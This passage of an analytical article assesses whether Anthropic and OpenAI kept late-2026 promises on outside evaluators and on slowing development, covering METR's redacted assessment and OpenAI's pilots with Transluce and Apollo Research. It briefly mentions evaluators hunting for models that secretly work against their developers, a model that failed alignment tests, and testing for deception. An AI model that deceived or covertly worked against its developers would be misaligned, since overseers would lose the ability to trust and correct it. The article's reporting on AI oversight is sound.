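METR guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, Anthropic would have been improving its models only about 1.2 times as fast as before without that help, instead of 1.9 times. The tests mostly have clear answers, so progress on messier work could be slower.

METR found that Anthropic had sped up, which was the first reason Amodei gave for slowing down. AP (2026) contrasted this finding with the calls for a slowdown, which made Anthropic look hypocritical. But most of the data came from before 12 September, so the assessment cannot show whether the company then slowed down.

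### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment. In return, METR could disclose any redactions and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that most of the evidence METR found most informative is missing, but they cannot judge that evidence themselves.

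A House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. On 4 December Pip White (2026), who runs the company's UK and Irish operations, refused to give the committee the unredacted version because it could help other developers go faster. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

METR's access still revealed something the public would not otherwise have learned. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) contrasts this with the private version METR read, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. The public wording was defensible but more reassuring than what the company believed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)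 did, however, agree that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low.

### OpenAI's narrower version

Ten days after Altman's promise, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors. The principles gave the company time to fix problems before anyone published them, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) named four organisations for a pilot: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

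Transluce, a nonprofit, will have six weeks from early December to examine OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) sets out the terms:

- OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access.
- It can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce can say if these affected its conclusions.
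- Transluce can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish results about it.
- The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full findings.

Transluce itself says this is "not comparable" to employee-like access. The ban on publishing results about internal models leaves a serious gap, because the Hugging Face break-in involved a model OpenAI had not released.

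Apollo Research gets more access. Six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI looking for signs that models secretly work against their developers, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). But if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. They also cannot publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently.

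Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read Slack, where employees talk to one another. She told NPR that employees help an evaluator find blind spots (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

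Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the pilot because OpenAI chose to run it, but concluded that it does not meet Altman's promise. He noted that OpenAI described the pilot as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and did not mention Altman's promise. OpenAI appears to be judging itself by the accord, which is easier to meet because companies pledged only to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

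### Did either company hold anything back?

OpenAI's biggest act of restraint was to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported on 28 September that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI had also delayed an earlier Astra model (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*), but it did so before Amodei's essay, so the essay cannot have caused that delay.

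OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited only weeks longer for a new model. OpenAI said in its announcement that the new model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. The company did refuse to sell a model that failed its tests, but its existing safety rules were meant for such cases, so it is hard to call the refusal a slowdown.

In an interview the day before the essay appeared, Altman also said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Postponing the sale may ease the pressure to grow, but it doesn't limit how fast OpenAI trains models. It also lets OpenAI put off the kind of disclosures Anthropic had to make to investors.

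Anthropic went ahead with its own share sale and released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had paused general releases of new advanced models. The pause is the clearest restraint either company has shown so far, but it came after investors had paid, and it applied to releases, not training.

The November releases are weaker evidence of bad faith than they look, because companies spend months preparing a model and probably did much of the work before the call to slow down. OpenAI also published data that month on how well its models predict unseen text, which Mowshowitz called "an excellent sign". METR calculated from the data that prediction error had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Most of the faster period also came before the September call.

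After 12 weeks, Anthropic seems to have largely kept its promise on evaluators, while OpenAI does not yet seem to have kept its own. Neither has shown that it slowed development, but a moderate slowdown would be hard to detect. If Anthropic cut its pace by a fifth, METR's estimate would fall from 1.9 to about 1.5, which is still within the current margin of error.

### What would count as keeping the promise?

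Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the assessments "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore what they find. Several events in 2027 should be informative:

- **OpenAI's next agreement.** Transluce and OpenAI intend to begin a fuller assessment early in the year. If evaluators can then read internal messages and talk freely to staff, Altman will have kept his promise late. If OpenAI lets the pilots lapse or renews them on the same terms, he will have broken it.
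- **METR's continued access to Anthropic.** Anthropic promised ongoing access, so ending it after one awkward assessment would break the promise. So would blocking a conclusion. Heavy redactions would not, but they would make the promise worth less.
- **The measured pace.** Repeated assessments should show capabilities rising more slowly than in mid-2026. If the rate keeps climbing while a company says it is pacing itself, the company will have broken the central promise, whatever access it gives evaluators.
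- **A dispute over a valuable model.** At some point an evaluator may say that a model needs more work while a rival is about to release one just as good. A company that waits, and keeps the model out of its own research too, will have shown that its promise can cost it something.
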